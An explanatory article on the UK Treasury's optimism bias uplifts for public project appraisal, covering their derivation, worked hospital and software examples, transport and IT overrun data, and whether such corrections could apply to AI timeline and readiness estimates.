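# Optimism Bias in Project Appraisal: The UK Treasury's Correction and Whether It Would Work for AI Timelines and Readiness Estimates

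## Estimates, outcomes and systematic optimism

Optimism bias, as the UK government uses the term, is the tendency to underestimate a project's cost and duration and overestimate its benefits. HM Treasury, the UK's finance ministry, tells public bodies to assume that their own estimates are biased in this way and to correct them. A team increases its own figure, the base estimate, by a percentage called the uplift, which reflects how far estimates for similar past projects were off. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) applies a 66% uplift to a civil engineering scheme with a base estimate of £100 million, raising the estimate to £166 million. Developers of artificial intelligence and the teams that work on the safety of their systems have also made many estimates that turned out wrong, but it is unclear whether the same method would improve them.

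### How a public project gets its estimate

Appraisal means comparing the costs, benefits and risks of different ways to reach a government objective before committing money. Government departments and their arm's length bodies must follow the official appraisal manual, HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), when a proposal involves significant public spending. The manual covers how to compare options, while politicians choose the objectives.

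The results go into a business case. The promoter is the organisation that proposes the project. Under HM Treasury's *Guidance on Developing Business Cases* (2026), it also develops the business case, and one named official is responsible for both the case and the project's delivery. The approver is whoever can reject the case, which may be a minister, the department's accounting officer (the official who answers to Parliament for its spending), or a committee of senior officials acting for that officer.

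Central government departments approve most of their own business cases. HM Treasury's *Treasury Approvals Process for projects and programmes* (2026) requires Treasury consent for a smaller group, such as those with a lifetime cost above the department's delegated limit or those that are novel or contentious. So a project's promoter and approver are usually different people in the same organisation.

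A project normally passes through three business case stages, each ending in a decision. In the strategic outline case, the team argues for change and narrows a long list of options to a short one. In the outline business case, it analyses the short list in detail and picks a preferred option. The full business case comes after suppliers have made their offers in procurement, and contains the final commercial and financial terms. One project therefore has at least three estimates, and the earliest is based on the least information. An overrun figure means little unless the reader knows which estimate it is measured from.

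### Measuring the miss

The engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald reviewed 50 large public projects for the Treasury, and Mott MacDonald's *Review of Large Public Procurement in the UK* (2002) contains the formula that the rest of this subject depends on:

optimism bias (%) = 100 × (actual − estimated) ÷ estimated

The actual figure, or outturn, is what the project cost, how long it took, or what it delivered. If a team expects a job to take 10 months and it takes 15, the bias is 100 × (15 − 10) ÷ 10, or 50%. A job that takes 8 months instead of 10 has a bias of −20%. For benefits, the signs have the opposite meaning, because an estimate was optimistic if the project delivered less than expected.

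The measured bias in a schedule can depend heavily on the starting point. Mott MacDonald separated works duration, which runs from the award of the contract to the delivery of benefits, from project duration, which starts at the business case. Suppose a team expects to spend 8 months reaching a contract and 10 months on the work. Reaching the contract actually takes 16 months, and the work takes 11. The bias is 10% for works duration but 50% for project duration, which was 27 months instead of 18. Both figures are correct, but applying one to an estimate of the other duration will produce a bad forecast.

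The term "optimism bias" also has more than one meaning. Psychologists use it for people's tendency to believe they are more likely to succeed, or safer from harm, than they really are. The Behavioural Insights Team's *A review of optimism bias, planning fallacy, sunk cost bias and groupthink* (2017), a study for the Department for Transport, uses the psychological meaning and notes that the department also speaks of "applying optimism bias" when it means adding an uplift. The Treasury's measure does not identify why an estimate was wrong, so a team that fooled itself and a team that shaded its figures to win approval can produce the same 50%. The cause matters only later, when considering whether a correction will still work once the people whose estimates it corrects respond to it.

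### Bias and spread

An average overrun of 50% does not mean that every project overruns by 50%. Forecast error has two parts. Bias, in the statistical sense, is the average miss in one direction; spread is the scatter of individual misses around that average. Statisticians usually square each miss, so that early and late ones cannot cancel out, and take the mean. The result splits exactly:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

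where variance is the measure of spread. An uplift works on the bias term.

Two hypothetical groups each contain five jobs, and every job has a base estimate of 10 months. The average job in each group takes 15 months, so the obvious uplift for both is 50%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Months each job took | 11, 13, 15, 17, 19 | 8, 9, 10, 11, 37 |
| Bias (months) | 5 | 5 |
| Variance | 8 | 122 |
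| Mean squared error, base estimate of 10 | 25 + 8 = 33 | 25 + 122 = 147 |
| Mean squared error, corrected estimate of 15 | 8 | 122 |
| Average size of miss, before and after (months) | 5.0, then 2.4 | 6.2, then 8.8 |

The uplift works fairly well in group A. It removes the bias and halves the typical miss, though two jobs in five still run late. In group B it removes the same bias but is nearly useless. It makes four good estimates bad and still leaves the fifth job 22 months late, so the average size of the miss increases.

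Even group A makes the method look slightly better than it is, because the uplift is calculated from the same five jobs it then corrects. In practice, appraisers calculate the uplift from old projects and apply it to a new one, which may not resemble them.

To allow for spread, an approver can instead use a range or a safer percentile. The P80 is the value that a project has an 80% chance of not exceeding. In group A, four in five jobs finish within 17 months, so a cautious approver might plan on 17 months instead of 15. HM Treasury describes the P90 cost of a road in the same way: if comparable roads are ranked from cheapest to most expensive, it is the cost of the road at the 90th percentile. The approver can use this figure to decide how much to hold in reserve, but it does not make the cost of any single road easier to predict.

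### The planning fallacy and the outside view

Mott MacDonald blamed systematically optimistic estimates on a failure to identify and manage risks, and most often on an inadequate business case that left requirements and scope undefined. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, pointed in *Over-optimism in government projects* (2013) to the complexity of projects and to how readily people inside an organisation challenge one another. The best-known explanation is psychological, and it also gave rise to the idea of using past cases to correct estimates.

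In *Intuitive Prediction*, a 1977 report that became a journal paper in 1979, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky distinguished between two kinds of evidence. Singular information concerns the case at hand, such as a new novel's author, style and plot. Distributional information concerns how similar cases turned out, such as how well novels of that type sell. People rely on singular information, even when it is scant, and neglect distributional information. Kahneman and Tversky called the resulting underestimates in planning the planning fallacy. They observed that it often occurs even where underestimating carries a penalty, so wishful thinking cannot fully explain it.

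Estimates are optimistic partly because planners see that each possible setback is unlikely and overlook the combined risk. If a project has ten independent possible setbacks, each with a 10% chance, the probability that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. According to Kahneman and Tversky, planners rarely fix this by adding some slack themselves, because they start from the original figure and stay too close to it.

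Their remedy was to ask how long similar projects usually take, instead of how this plan might fail. That requires a reference class, a set of similar, finished projects whose estimates and outcomes are both on record. They also noticed that such a class is easier to find when overruns are expressed as percentages, because development projects in different technologies have little in common in absolute cost, but their percentage overruns can be compared. The Treasury's formula also uses the percentage overrun.

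Kahneman and Dan Lovallo developed the contrast between the "inside view" and the "outside view" in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). Planners habitually take the inside view, treating a problem as unique and building the forecast from a scenario. The outside view bases the forecast on similar cases.

Kahneman's favourite illustration was a failed forecast by his own team, which was writing a school textbook. As he recalled in McKinsey Quarterly, he asked each member to write down privately how long a finished draft would take, and the answers ran from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert about comparable groups. According to Collins's *The outside view*, the expert said that about 40% of those groups had never finished, that the rest had taken seven to ten years, and that the present team was slightly below average. Yet the expert's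 own estimate had been roughly two years, like everyone else's. The book took eight years, a bias of 300% against an estimate of two.

The story is weak evidence. Kahneman regarded the closeness of the outside forecast as a fluke, and he and Tversky had warned that nobody had systematically tested their procedures. The story does show a problem with the formula, which can't be used to calculate a bias for the 40% who gave up, because they have no completion date. A record of only finished projects therefore leaves out some of the worst forecasts.

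### Four kinds of AI estimate

At least four different estimates are called "AI timelines" or are closely related to them, but people often don't distinguish between them. A correction that suits one estimate may be wrong for another.

A capability forecast is an estimate of when AI systems will be able to do a stated thing, whoever builds them. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion in 1997, 39 years after the prediction, which is a bias of 290%. Other capability forecasts have given dates that were too late. Forecasters rarely have a finished project to compare with. Kahneman and Tversky gave the date of an effective cure for leukaemia as an example of a question with little or no useful distributional evidence, and many capability questions seem similar.

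A delivery schedule is a developer's estimate of when it will finish or release its own product or research. For example, OpenAI planned to begin a limited test of a new ChatGPT voice mode in late June 2024, then announced that it needed another month, and began the test at the end of July. Delivery schedules are the closest equivalent to the Treasury's works duration, because one organisation controls most of the work and the end point is easy to observe.

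Deployment readiness is about whether, or when, a system will work as intended for its real users. In April 2019 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said that more than a million Tesla cars would be able to operate as driverless taxis in 2020. The cars existed and the company kept shipping software for them, but they could not work as unsupervised taxis on public roads by then. When Tesla opened a small taxi service in Texas in June 2025, an employee rode in each car as a monitor. In the Treasury's terms, this is closer to a shortfall in benefits than to a delay in construction.

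Safety readiness concerns when, or whether, the tests and safeguards for a system will be adequate. In July 2023 OpenAI gave a new team four years to solve the core technical problems of keeping humans in control of AI systems much smarter than themselves. This was more a target than a forecast, but it had a date, July 2027. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. As with the abandoned textbooks, there will be no clear outturn to put in the formula. Even if the programme had been completed, it would still be unclear who decides whether the safeguards are adequate.

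### What a correction needs

The Treasury's method is simple enough that its requirements are easy to overlook. There are five.

1. Errors run in a known direction. An uplift pushes every estimate the same way. If about half of a developer's forecasts come true late and half early, lengthening them all will spoil as many as it mends.

2. The size of the errors is stable within a class of projects. Group B had a perfectly good average and it was no guide to any of its members. The average also has to hold over time, or the uplift will describe a kind of project that no longer exists.

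3. Someone records dated estimates and outturns, including those of abandoned projects. "Soon" is not an estimate that anyone can score. For major government projects HM Treasury requires departments to share progress data regularly, and to publish a business case within four months of Treasury approval for those in its portfolio of the largest.

4. The estimator does not offset the correction. Offsetting means lowering the base estimate in anticipation of the uplift. A team that wants the approver to see 10 months, and expects an uplift of 50%, can submit 6.7 months and get exactly the answer it wanted.

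5. Someone able to say no uses the corrected figure. Where a project has not met the recommendations of its reviewers, HM Treasury may withhold funding, defer approval or cancel. Its supplementary guidance, HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias*, ties the correction to that power: if the remaining adjustment is still high, the approver should normally refuse, or agree only on conditions such as further research and costing.

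## The Treasury's correction, step by step

Until 2003, UK appraisers allowed for optimism, if at all, only through the discount rate, the annual percentage by which they mark down future costs and benefits. HM Treasury introduced an explicit correction in the 2003 edition of the Green Book and cut the discount rate from 6% to 3.5%, explaining that the old rate had often included other allowances. A benefit of £100 ten years away counts as £56 at 6% and £71 at 3.5%, so the old rate did reduce inflated claims about the distant future. But it did not correct a building cost in the first year, and it made later costs look smaller, when an underestimated cost needs to be raised. An explicit percentage is applied only to the estimate that needs it, and the team's own figure stays visible beside it.

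### The rule in the 2026 Green Book

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) requires appraisers to make explicit adjustments at the start of an appraisal, raising estimated costs and durations and lowering estimated benefits. They should base the size of the adjustment first on the organisation's own record, meaning the average gap between its past estimates and the actual results. They should also look at the errors in similar proposals, including those of similar public bodies. Only an organisation with no such evidence can use generic percentages.

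Suppose an agency has finished three computer systems, which overran their cost estimates by 20%, 35% and 65%. The average is 40%, so a fourth system with a base estimate of £10 million would enter the appraisal at £14 million. Without that record, the agency would start from the generic figure for software, and the same system would enter at £30 million. The agency's own figure is more relevant, but it comes from only three projects, and leaving out the worst one would lower it to 27.5%. The Green Book's section on optimism bias sets no minimum number of past projects.

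Some departments publish percentages for their own field. The Department for Transport has had a set since 2004, when it issued *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning*, by the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg and his collaborators.

### The generic percentages

The fallback figures are in HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* on optimism bias, and come from Mott MacDonald's study of past projects.

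| Project type | Capital cost, upper | Capital cost, lower | Works duration, upper | Works duration, lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 24% | 2% | 4% | 1% |
| Non-standard buildings | 51% | 4% | 39% | 2% |
| Standard civil engineering | 44% | 3% | 20% | 1% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 66% | 6% | 25% | 3% |
| Equipment/development | 200% | 10% | 54% | 10% |
| Outsourcing | 41% (operating cost) | 0% (operating cost) | none | none |

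The column names are misleading. The upper bound is the mean bias that Mott MacDonald found at the outline business case stage in conventionally procured projects. Many projects can do worse, and HM Treasury warns that a team at an earlier stage may need a larger adjustment. The lower bound is the level to aim for by the time the contract is signed, if the team has managed its risks well. The table gives no percentiles or other measure of spread, so an approver cannot use it to work out how much money would cover four projects in five. The duration percentages cover only the works, not the time needed to reach a contract.

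HM Treasury has not replaced these figures for a long time. The web page for its *Green Book supplementary guidance* (2013) lists no update since April 2013. In a presentation, *The 2020 Green Book review and Refresh*, the Treasury promised "new extended Optimism Bias values" for early 2021, but its worked examples of June 2026 still use the 2013 guidance. The Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 One year on* (2026) describes progress on six reforms to appraisal, which do not include new percentages.

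### Equipment and development

The equipment/development row has the highest upper bound in both columns. It covers manufactured equipment, software and systems development, and "leading edge projects" of any kind. It is the closest match in the table to an AI developer's delivery schedule.

For a software system with a base estimate of £10 million and 24 months, the upper bound gives £30 million and 37 months, and the lower bound gives £11 million and a little over 26 months. The two costs differ by £19 million, almost twice the base estimate, so the appraiser's judgement about where the project belongs between them matters more than the base estimate does.

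HM Treasury separates standard projects from non-standard ones for buildings and civil engineering, but not for equipment and development. A routine payroll system and a system that depends on an unproven technique therefore both start at 200%, which is probably too much for the payroll system and could be too little for the other. The average for such a mixed class may resemble the one for group B in the earlier example, which was correct but described none of the jobs.

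### The five steps

The appraiser first chooses a project type. A building or civil engineering project is non-standard if it is innovative, mostly unique, or unusually complex or difficult to construct. A general hospital is normally a standard building and a specialist hospital a non-standard one. Where standard and non-standard parts are physically inseparable and both are substantial, the appraiser takes a weighted average. In HM Treasury's example, a building is 30% non-standard and 70% standard by value, so its cost uplift is 0.3 × 51% + 0.7 × 24%, or 32.1%. (HM Treasury sets the threshold for "substantial" at 35%, which its own example does not meet.)

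The appraiser must treat equipment, software and outsourcing as separate projects within the same programme, even when they are part of a building, and this can change the total a great deal. If a £100 million specialist hospital consists of an £80 million building and a £20 million computer system, the uplift is £40.8 million for the building and £40 million for the computer system. The computer system is a fifth of the base estimate but accounts for about half of the correction.

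In step two, the appraiser always starts from the upper bound, even if the project seems well run. Any reduction has to come in step three, and the team has to justify it.

For that purpose, HM Treasury divides each upper bound among contributory factors, such as an inadequate business case, poor contractors or a high degree of innovation. Each factor has a share of the bias, and the shares add up to about 100%. The appraiser gives each one a mitigation factor between 0, where the team has done nothing about the problem, and 1, where it has dealt with it fully. The remaining bias is then:

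remaining bias = upper bound × (1 − sum of each share × its mitigation factor)

The shares show which kinds of work can lower the estimate. In equipment and development, the business case accounts for 20% of the duration bias and 18% of the cost bias. Innovation accounts for 20% and 17%, and technology, which includes both technical limits and unexpected advances, for 19% and 18%. A software team that fully mitigated every factor except innovation and technology would still have a bias of 21% on duration (39% of 54%) and 70% on cost (35% of 200%). Both are far above the lower bound of 10%. Good contracts and a clear specification reduce the correction, but much of it remains until the team has shown that the technology works.

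In step four, the appraiser applies the remaining percentage to the base estimate. For costs, that estimate is the present value, the total after discounting. The appraiser corrects the duration the same way.

Step five is a review. HM Treasury requires "clear and tangible evidence" of mitigation before anyone reduces the uplift, and says that someone independent should verify that evidence. It names the Gateway Review process, in which reviewers from outside the project examine the project before each major decision. In the current version, described in HM Treasury's 2026 business case guidance, a review takes place before each of the three business cases is approved. Reviewers investigate the assumptions in the outline business case, and at the full business case they check that the project is still affordable and achievable in the proposed time. After approval, they review the project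 again before the service goes live, and then repeatedly during the service's life to check whether the benefits are appearing.

The mitigation factor is the weak point. HM Treasury defines the two ends of the scale and says values in between represent partial mitigation, but it gives no test for telling 0.4 from 0.8. Independent reviewers can more easily confirm that a site survey exists than that it removed 40% of a problem. The team proposing the reduction may also want the project to go ahead.

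### A hospital

HM Treasury works through the method for a specialist hospital with a base estimate of £100 million. The hospital is a non-standard building, so its uplift starts at 51%, which raises the estimate to £151 million. The team has acted on five of the contributory factors.

| Contributory factor | Share of cost bias | Mitigation factor | Reduction | Cost of mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
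| Poor contractor capabilities | 5% | 1.0 | 5% | £0 |
| Design complexity | 3% | 1.0 | 3% | £140,000 |
| Inadequate business case | 23% | 0.4 | 9.2% | £700,000 |
| Poor project intelligence | 6% | 1.0 | 6% | £10,000 |
| Site characteristics | 1% | 1.0 | 1% | £40,000 |

The actions are ordinary. The team will consider only contractors that have delivered this type of project before. It is reusing a design that recently succeeded on a similar scheme and working with key members of the team that produced it. It has also researched demand. The hospital trust has owned the site for at least 20 years and investigated it within the last five. The business case gets only 0.4 because it still lacks detail.

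Together these remove about 24% of the bias. The remaining uplift is 76% of 51%, or about 39%, so the estimate falls by £12 million to £139 million. The mitigation adds £0.89 million.

Much of this depends on how the appraiser scores the business case. If the score had been 0.8 instead of 0.4, the uplift would be 34%, and the estimate would fall by another £5 million without any change to the building.

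The calculation for time is the same, with slightly different shares. Adding the upper bound of 39% to the base estimate of 28 months for the works gives 38.9 months. The five mitigations remove 23.8% of the bias, leaving an uplift of 29.7% and a corrected duration of 36.3 months.

By contract award, the hospital's uplifts should ideally have fallen to their lower bounds, 4% on cost and 2% on duration. HM Treasury assumes that managing the risks has cost £7 million by then, so the final estimate is £111 million and 28.6 months. The base estimate stays at £100 million and 28 months throughout. The correction is large when the team knows little, and shrinks as the team replaces a general allowance for problems with work on specific risks. If the hospital still overruns by 30% after contract award, the small final uplift will not cover it, however realistic the first uplift was.

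### Option Spruce and the contingency

HM Treasury's newer example, Option Spruce, reduces the adjustment by subtracting the cost of prevented risks in pounds instead of using shares and mitigation factors. Spruce is the £100 million civil engineering scheme with the 66% uplift mentioned earlier. The team identifies a risk that would add £30 million to the cost and prevents it entirely with a measure costing £10 million. The adjustment falls from £66 million to £36 million, and the initial investment rises from £100 million to £110 million. The total therefore falls from £166 million to £146 million.

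Subtracting the full £30 million is right only if the risk was certain to occur. The £66 million is an average overrun, and a risk contributes to that average its cost multiplied by its probability. If this risk had a 50% chance of occurring, preventing it would reduce the expected overrun by £15 million, so the adjustment should fall to £51 million and the total to £161 million. At a probability of one in three, the £10 million measure would only break even.

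The remaining £36 million becomes the contingency, which HM Treasury defines as the remaining optimism bias adjustment plus the value of any risks the team has not prevented. Spruce has no other identified risks, so nothing needs adding. If the team had identified the £30 million risk and done nothing about it, the definition read literally would give a contingency of £66 million plus £30 million, or £96 million. That would count the risk twice if the 66% already reflects risks of this kind, as an average from past projects should.

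The project team does not normally receive the contingency. The £10 million for prevention goes into the project's core costs, but the £36 million appears in the financial part of the business case as a guide to how much the approving authority may need. Because the government insures itself, the organisation uses the sum to plan its reserves across its projects. An approver can therefore accept a corrected estimate of £146 million for Spruce and still give the team a budget of £110 million to deliver it.

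### Benefits and switching values

The method is much weaker on benefits. The 2026 Green Book requires appraisers to lower their benefit estimates, but the generic table has no percentage for doing so. HM Treasury explains that Mott MacDonald lacked the data to recommend one for benefits, or for operating costs outside outsourcing. A team with no historical data of its own must instead test how wrong its estimate could be before the decision would change.

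A switching value is the value of an assumption at which an option stops being worthwhile. HM Treasury gives the example of Option Willow, a five-year project to improve a public service that needs an initial investment of £2 million. Its benefits have a present value of £3.54 million and its other costs £0.958 million. The project breaks even when the initial investment reaches £3.54 million − £0.958 million, or £2.582 million, so the investment could overrun by 29% before the project stopped being worthwhile.

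The appraiser can compare that 29% with the uplifts in the generic table. If Willow were a standard building, the 24% uplift would leave it slightly worthwhile. If it were a non-standard building, the 51% uplift would put it well past its switching value, and if it were a software project, it would fail by a wide margin.

The same calculation works for benefits. Willow's costs total £2.958 million, so its benefits can fall by about 16% before it breaks even. This switching value measures how much error the decision can tolerate, whereas the uplift estimates how much error to expect. HM Treasury tells appraisers to ask how likely such a shortfall is, but for benefits they have no table to compare it with. A team without past data has only its own opinion, which the correction was supposed to improve on.

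Small errors in several assumptions can add up to a 16% shortfall. For an example of adjusting benefits, the Green Book refers local bodies to HM Treasury's *Supporting public service transformation* (2014), which covers programmes such as helping people into work or reducing truancy. Its method starts with the number of people at risk, then estimates the share who will engage with the service, the share of those who will stay until the end, and the service's success rate. If these three rates are each 10% lower than expected, the benefit is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73% of the estimate. That 27% shortfall would make Willow a loss.

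Digital projects have similar chains of assumptions. The UK government's *Digital and Data Benefits framework* recommends testing different scenarios for assumptions such as how many users adopt a system and how much time it saves them. These tests are useful, but unlike an uplift, they do not change the central estimate, so a team can test a pessimistic scenario and still put its optimistic one in the business case.

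Crossing a switching value does not automatically end a project. HM Treasury allows for benefits that cannot be expressed in money, so an option may still be worth approving after rigorous scrutiny even if its measured costs exceed its measured benefits.

### What the approver does with the remaining bias

The remaining uplift on cost and duration corrects the estimate and also shows the approver how much of the project is still unsettled. Under paragraph 3.19 of HM Treasury's supplementary guidance, a project should generally proceed if its remaining bias is "appropriately low", and otherwise be refused or made subject to conditions.

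How low the remaining bias must be depends on the stage. A large bias may be acceptable in a strategic outline case, when the team is asking for permission to study the options, but would not normally be acceptable in a full business case, when the team is about to commit to a supplier. HM Treasury gives no numerical limit for either. The hospital's 39% is reasonable for an outline business case with gaps in it. Just before contract award, the same figure would give the approver good reason to send the case back, because it is nearly ten times the lower bound.

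The rule is hardest on projects that depend on new technology. The software team that fixed everything except innovation and technology still had a cost bias of 70%. To reduce it, the team would have to test the technology before asking for full approval, or ask for a smaller sum to find out whether it works, because better paperwork would not lower the figure.

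## Where the percentages come from

The 200% cost uplift for software comes from Mott MacDonald's 2002 study and appears to be based on a single project, which had little to do with software. Most of the other generic percentages draw on more projects. The Department for Transport has since paid for much larger collections of past projects, and the newest gives very different figures for software.

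### Fifty projects

HM Treasury gave Mott MacDonald a list of 60 projects from across government, and the consultancy added 20. All were worth more than £40 million at 2001 prices and dated from the previous 20 years. The consultancy dropped 30 for lack of information, which left 50.

Of the 50 projects, 39 followed conventional procurement, in which the public body pays for the work and keeps most of the risk. On average they cost 47% more than estimated, and the works took 17% longer.

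| Project type | Conventional projects listed | Average cost overrun | Average works overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 14 | 24% | 4% |
| Non-standard buildings | 7 | 51% | 39% |
| Standard civil engineering | 3 | 44% | 34% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 13 | 66% | 15% |
| Equipment/development | 1 | 214% | 54% |
| Outsourcing | 1 | 41% (operating cost) | none |

Some averages come from even fewer projects than the table shows, because the consultancy excluded a project from any calculation for which it lacked data.

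HM Treasury's upper bounds mostly repeat these averages. The main exceptions are the duration figures for civil engineering, where Mott MacDonald lowered the standard figure from 34% to 20% and raised the non-standard one from 15% to 25%. The 34% came from three roads at most, and one project with a major environmental problem strongly influenced that group's results. The consultancy explained that it had left out the worst outliers and allowed for recent improvements in procurement. Those adjustments could explain the reduction but not the increase, so at least one of the upper bounds must rest partly on judgement.

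### What the averages conceal

Across all projects with usable data, including the privately financed ones, the mean cost overrun was 38% and the median was 19%. The mean overrun in works duration was 15% and the median was 7%. A few projects with very large overruns raised the means, so an uplift equal to the mean would have been too large for more than half of the sample.

The consultancy could not always tell whether an original estimate included contingency. Suppose a team estimates £100 million, adds £10 million for contingency, and spends £150 million. The overrun is 50% against the base estimate but 36% against the figure with contingency. If some of the recorded estimates included contingency, the study understates the bias in the base estimates.

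The starting point varied too. For conventional projects, Mott MacDonald measured from the strategic outline case or the outline business case, depending on which it could find. The stage affects the result, since the average cost overrun across the study was 38% when measured from the business case but 21% from contract award. When Flyvbjerg examined the figures in 2004, he could not establish exactly which stage the recommended uplifts referred to or which percentile they represented.

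Other evidence at the time pointed to smaller overruns. A Treasury unit had followed 807 public works projects, with an average value of about £11 million, and found a mean cost overrun of 12% in 1994–95, down from 37.6% four years earlier in the same series. A separate set of 283 projects worth at least £10 million each had a mean overrun of 19%. Mott MacDonald could not fully reconcile these results with its own. It chose the higher figures out of prudence, reasoning that a team could reduce a high uplift by showing that it managed its project well.

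Starting with a deliberately high figure is a reasonable way to put pressure on a project team but a poor way to make a forecast, because it will overcorrect the average project unless the later reductions happen to be the right size. The bias may also change quickly, judging by the Treasury unit's series. If it really fell by two-thirds in four years, a percentage averaged over 20 years was already out of date when it was first used.

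### A shiplift and the software uplift

Mott MacDonald acknowledged that a single project had "greatly affected" the 214% average for equipment and development projects. Its list of projects contains only one conventional project of that type, the Faslane Shiplift, which lifts submarines out of the water at a Scottish naval base. The average therefore seems to be one project's overrun, which the consultancy rounded down to 200%. The consultancy said the figure was consistent with its wider experience of such projects, but published no data on that experience.

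The percentages for the contributory factors have the same problem. In the data recorded for equipment and development, the inadequate business case accounts for 58% of the cost overrun, and innovation and technology account for none of it. In the table that appraisers use, the business case accounts for 18%, and innovation and technology together account for 35%. The table's percentages cannot have come from the study's sample and are expert opinion. They are plausible for software, where unproven technology often causes trouble, and they produced the 70% cost bias that remained for the software team in the earlier example.

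Two of the study's footnotes limit the figure further. In one, Mott MacDonald observes that clients tended to abandon equipment and development projects once the overrun reached 150%. If so, few finished projects could have reached 200%, and projects in that much trouble were usually cancelled, which the formula cannot measure. In the other, Mott MacDonald warns against applying the guidance directly to projects with a large element of research, which makes it difficult to use on AI.

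### The comparison with private finance

The other 11 projects came under the Private Finance Initiative (PFI) or similar arrangements, in which a private consortium pays for an asset and often runs it, and the public body pays an annual charge. Their average overruns were 1% on cost and −1% on works duration, against 47% and 17% for the conventional projects. This difference mattered politically because, as *The Private Finance Initiative* (Pollock, 2013) explains, the government accepted that private finance was more expensive but argued that the transfer of risk made up for it.

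*An Examination of the UK Treasury's Evidence Base* (Pollock, Price and Player 2007, first published in 2005) reviewed five studies that the Treasury had cited to show that private finance reduced overruns. It found that only one, by Mott MacDonald, even claimed to compare private finance with public procurement, and that this study covered just 11 of 451 PFI projects. Pollock, Price and Player considered the result uninterpretable because of the small sample, selection bias and flaws in the analysis, and concluded that the Green Book favoured PFI. According to CUPE, a Canadian public employees' union that reported the critique, the comparison of overruns covered 39 public schemes and three PFI schemes, measured from different baselines.

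The complaint about baselines is right, and the study itself supports it. Mott MacDonald measured PFI projects from the full business case, when much of the uncertainty had gone, and said the lower figures for these projects were therefore "not surprising". It also counted only the client's extra capital payments on PFI projects, so an overrun absorbed by the private contractor would not appear. PFI projects also took twice as long to reach a contract, and works duration does not include that delay.

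In the same study, the consultancy came closest to a reply when it argued that PFI also passed risks to whoever could best manage them and forced public bodies to define what they wanted before signing. Both effects may be real, but the data cannot separate them from the effect of the later starting point. The National Infrastructure Commission's *Evaluating the performance of private financing and traditional procurement* (2019) still described the two models as inherently different and hard to compare.

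The critique weakens the case for PFI more than the case for the uplifts. An early baseline makes the comparison with PFI unfair, but it is correct for an uplift that appraisers will apply at the same early stage. However, the study mixed two early stages without reporting how many projects came from each, which is a problem for the uplifts.

### From one percentage to a distribution

For transport, Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI replaced the single average with a distribution. They began with 353 projects, rejected 85 for poor data, and kept the 252 in Europe or North America. They ranked the cost overruns within each type of project and read off an uplift for each percentile.

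| Project type | Projects (UK) | Uplift at P50 | Uplift at P80 | Uplift at P90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 172 (128) | 15% | 32% | 45% |
| Rail | 46 (3) | 40% | 57% | 68% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 (4) | 23% | 55% | 83% |

A road with a base estimate of £100 million would therefore need a budget of £115 million for an even chance of staying within it, and £132 million for an 80% chance. The distribution also separates typical overruns from extreme ones, which an average would not. Railways typically overran by more than bridges and tunnels, but the worst overruns on bridges and tunnels were larger than the worst on railways. A cautious approver would hold more in reserve for a tunnel than for a railway, even though the railway is more likely to need some of its reserve.

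Hardly any of the rail, bridge and tunnel projects were British. The team found no statistically significant difference between the British and foreign projects, but with only three British railways, the test could have detected only a very large one. Flyvbjerg thought the uplifts were probably too low, partly because managers whose projects went badly have a reason to withhold their figures or choose flattering ones.

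Flyvbjerg could not apply the new method to software because his database had no IT projects. He also could not obtain the distribution behind Mott MacDonald's range of 10% to 200%, and if the 200% did come from one shiplift, no distribution existed. He therefore copied the range into the transport guidance with a note that no distribution was available.

### Seven thousand projects

The department commissioned an update from Oxford Global Projects, a consultancy that now holds Flyvbjerg's database. *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) added distributions for schedules, benefits and operating costs, and gave separate cost and schedule figures for each of the three business case stages. The peer reviewers counted 7,043 projects, of which three-quarters were IT projects and 6% were British.

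De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2021) reviewed the work in *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research* and judged it rigorous on the whole and its recommendations plausible. They could not repeat the analysis because the data were confidential. They asked for the uplifts to be tested on projects that had not been used to calculate them, which is needed to learn whether the percentages have any predictive value.

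The figures for the different stages should be read with particular caution. Oxford Global Projects reported that the median overrun stays the same from the strategic outline case to the full business case and only the worst outcomes become less extreme, and suggested that this is because teams hold on to their first estimates. But the mean cost overrun is 25 to 27 percentage points higher at the strategic outline case for every type of project except land purchases, including railways, buildings and computer systems. Differences measured separately for each type would hardly be so similar. The consultancy probably measured the difference in a pooled sample and added it to each type's figure. If so, the early-stage figures for software are partly based on other types of project.

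The appropriate uplift also depends on which estimate it is added to. The department's guidance at the time set a 3% cost uplift for a road at the full business case, and Oxford Global Projects reported a mean overrun of 22%. De Reyck and colleagues suggested that both could be reasonable, because the department applied its 3% to an estimate that already included the expected cost of identified risks, while the 22% applies to the base estimate alone.

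### The software figures

At the full business case, the IT projects had the following results. The international figures include the British projects.

| Measure | Projects | Median | Mean | 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost overrun, international | 5,303 | 0% | 42% | 50% |
| Cost overrun, UK | 171 | 0% | 9% | 30% |
| Schedule overrun, international | 1,318 | 0% | 28% | 58% |
| Schedule overrun, UK | 36 | 51% | 78% | 140% |
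| Change in benefits, international | 211 | 0% | −21% | −85% |
| Change in benefits, UK | 16 | −14% | −29% | −75% |

Internationally, the typical IT project finished on time and on budget. In the UK, the typical project also finished on budget but took 50% longer than planned, and one in five took at least 2.4 times as long as planned. The British schedule figures are uncertain because they come from only 36 projects, though this is above the minimum of 20 that Oxford Global Projects set for using national data. Oxford Global Projects tested whether British roads and railways differ from foreign ones, but did not do the same for IT projects. Most of the international cost data is North American, and the British sample may contain more large government systems.

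The figures for benefits are even less certain. One table in Oxford Global Projects's study gives the international mean as −21% and another gives it as +21%. De Reyck and colleagues took the positive figure to mean that IT projects deliver more than promised. The 80th percentile is clearer, with about one project in five delivering no more than 15% of the expected benefits.

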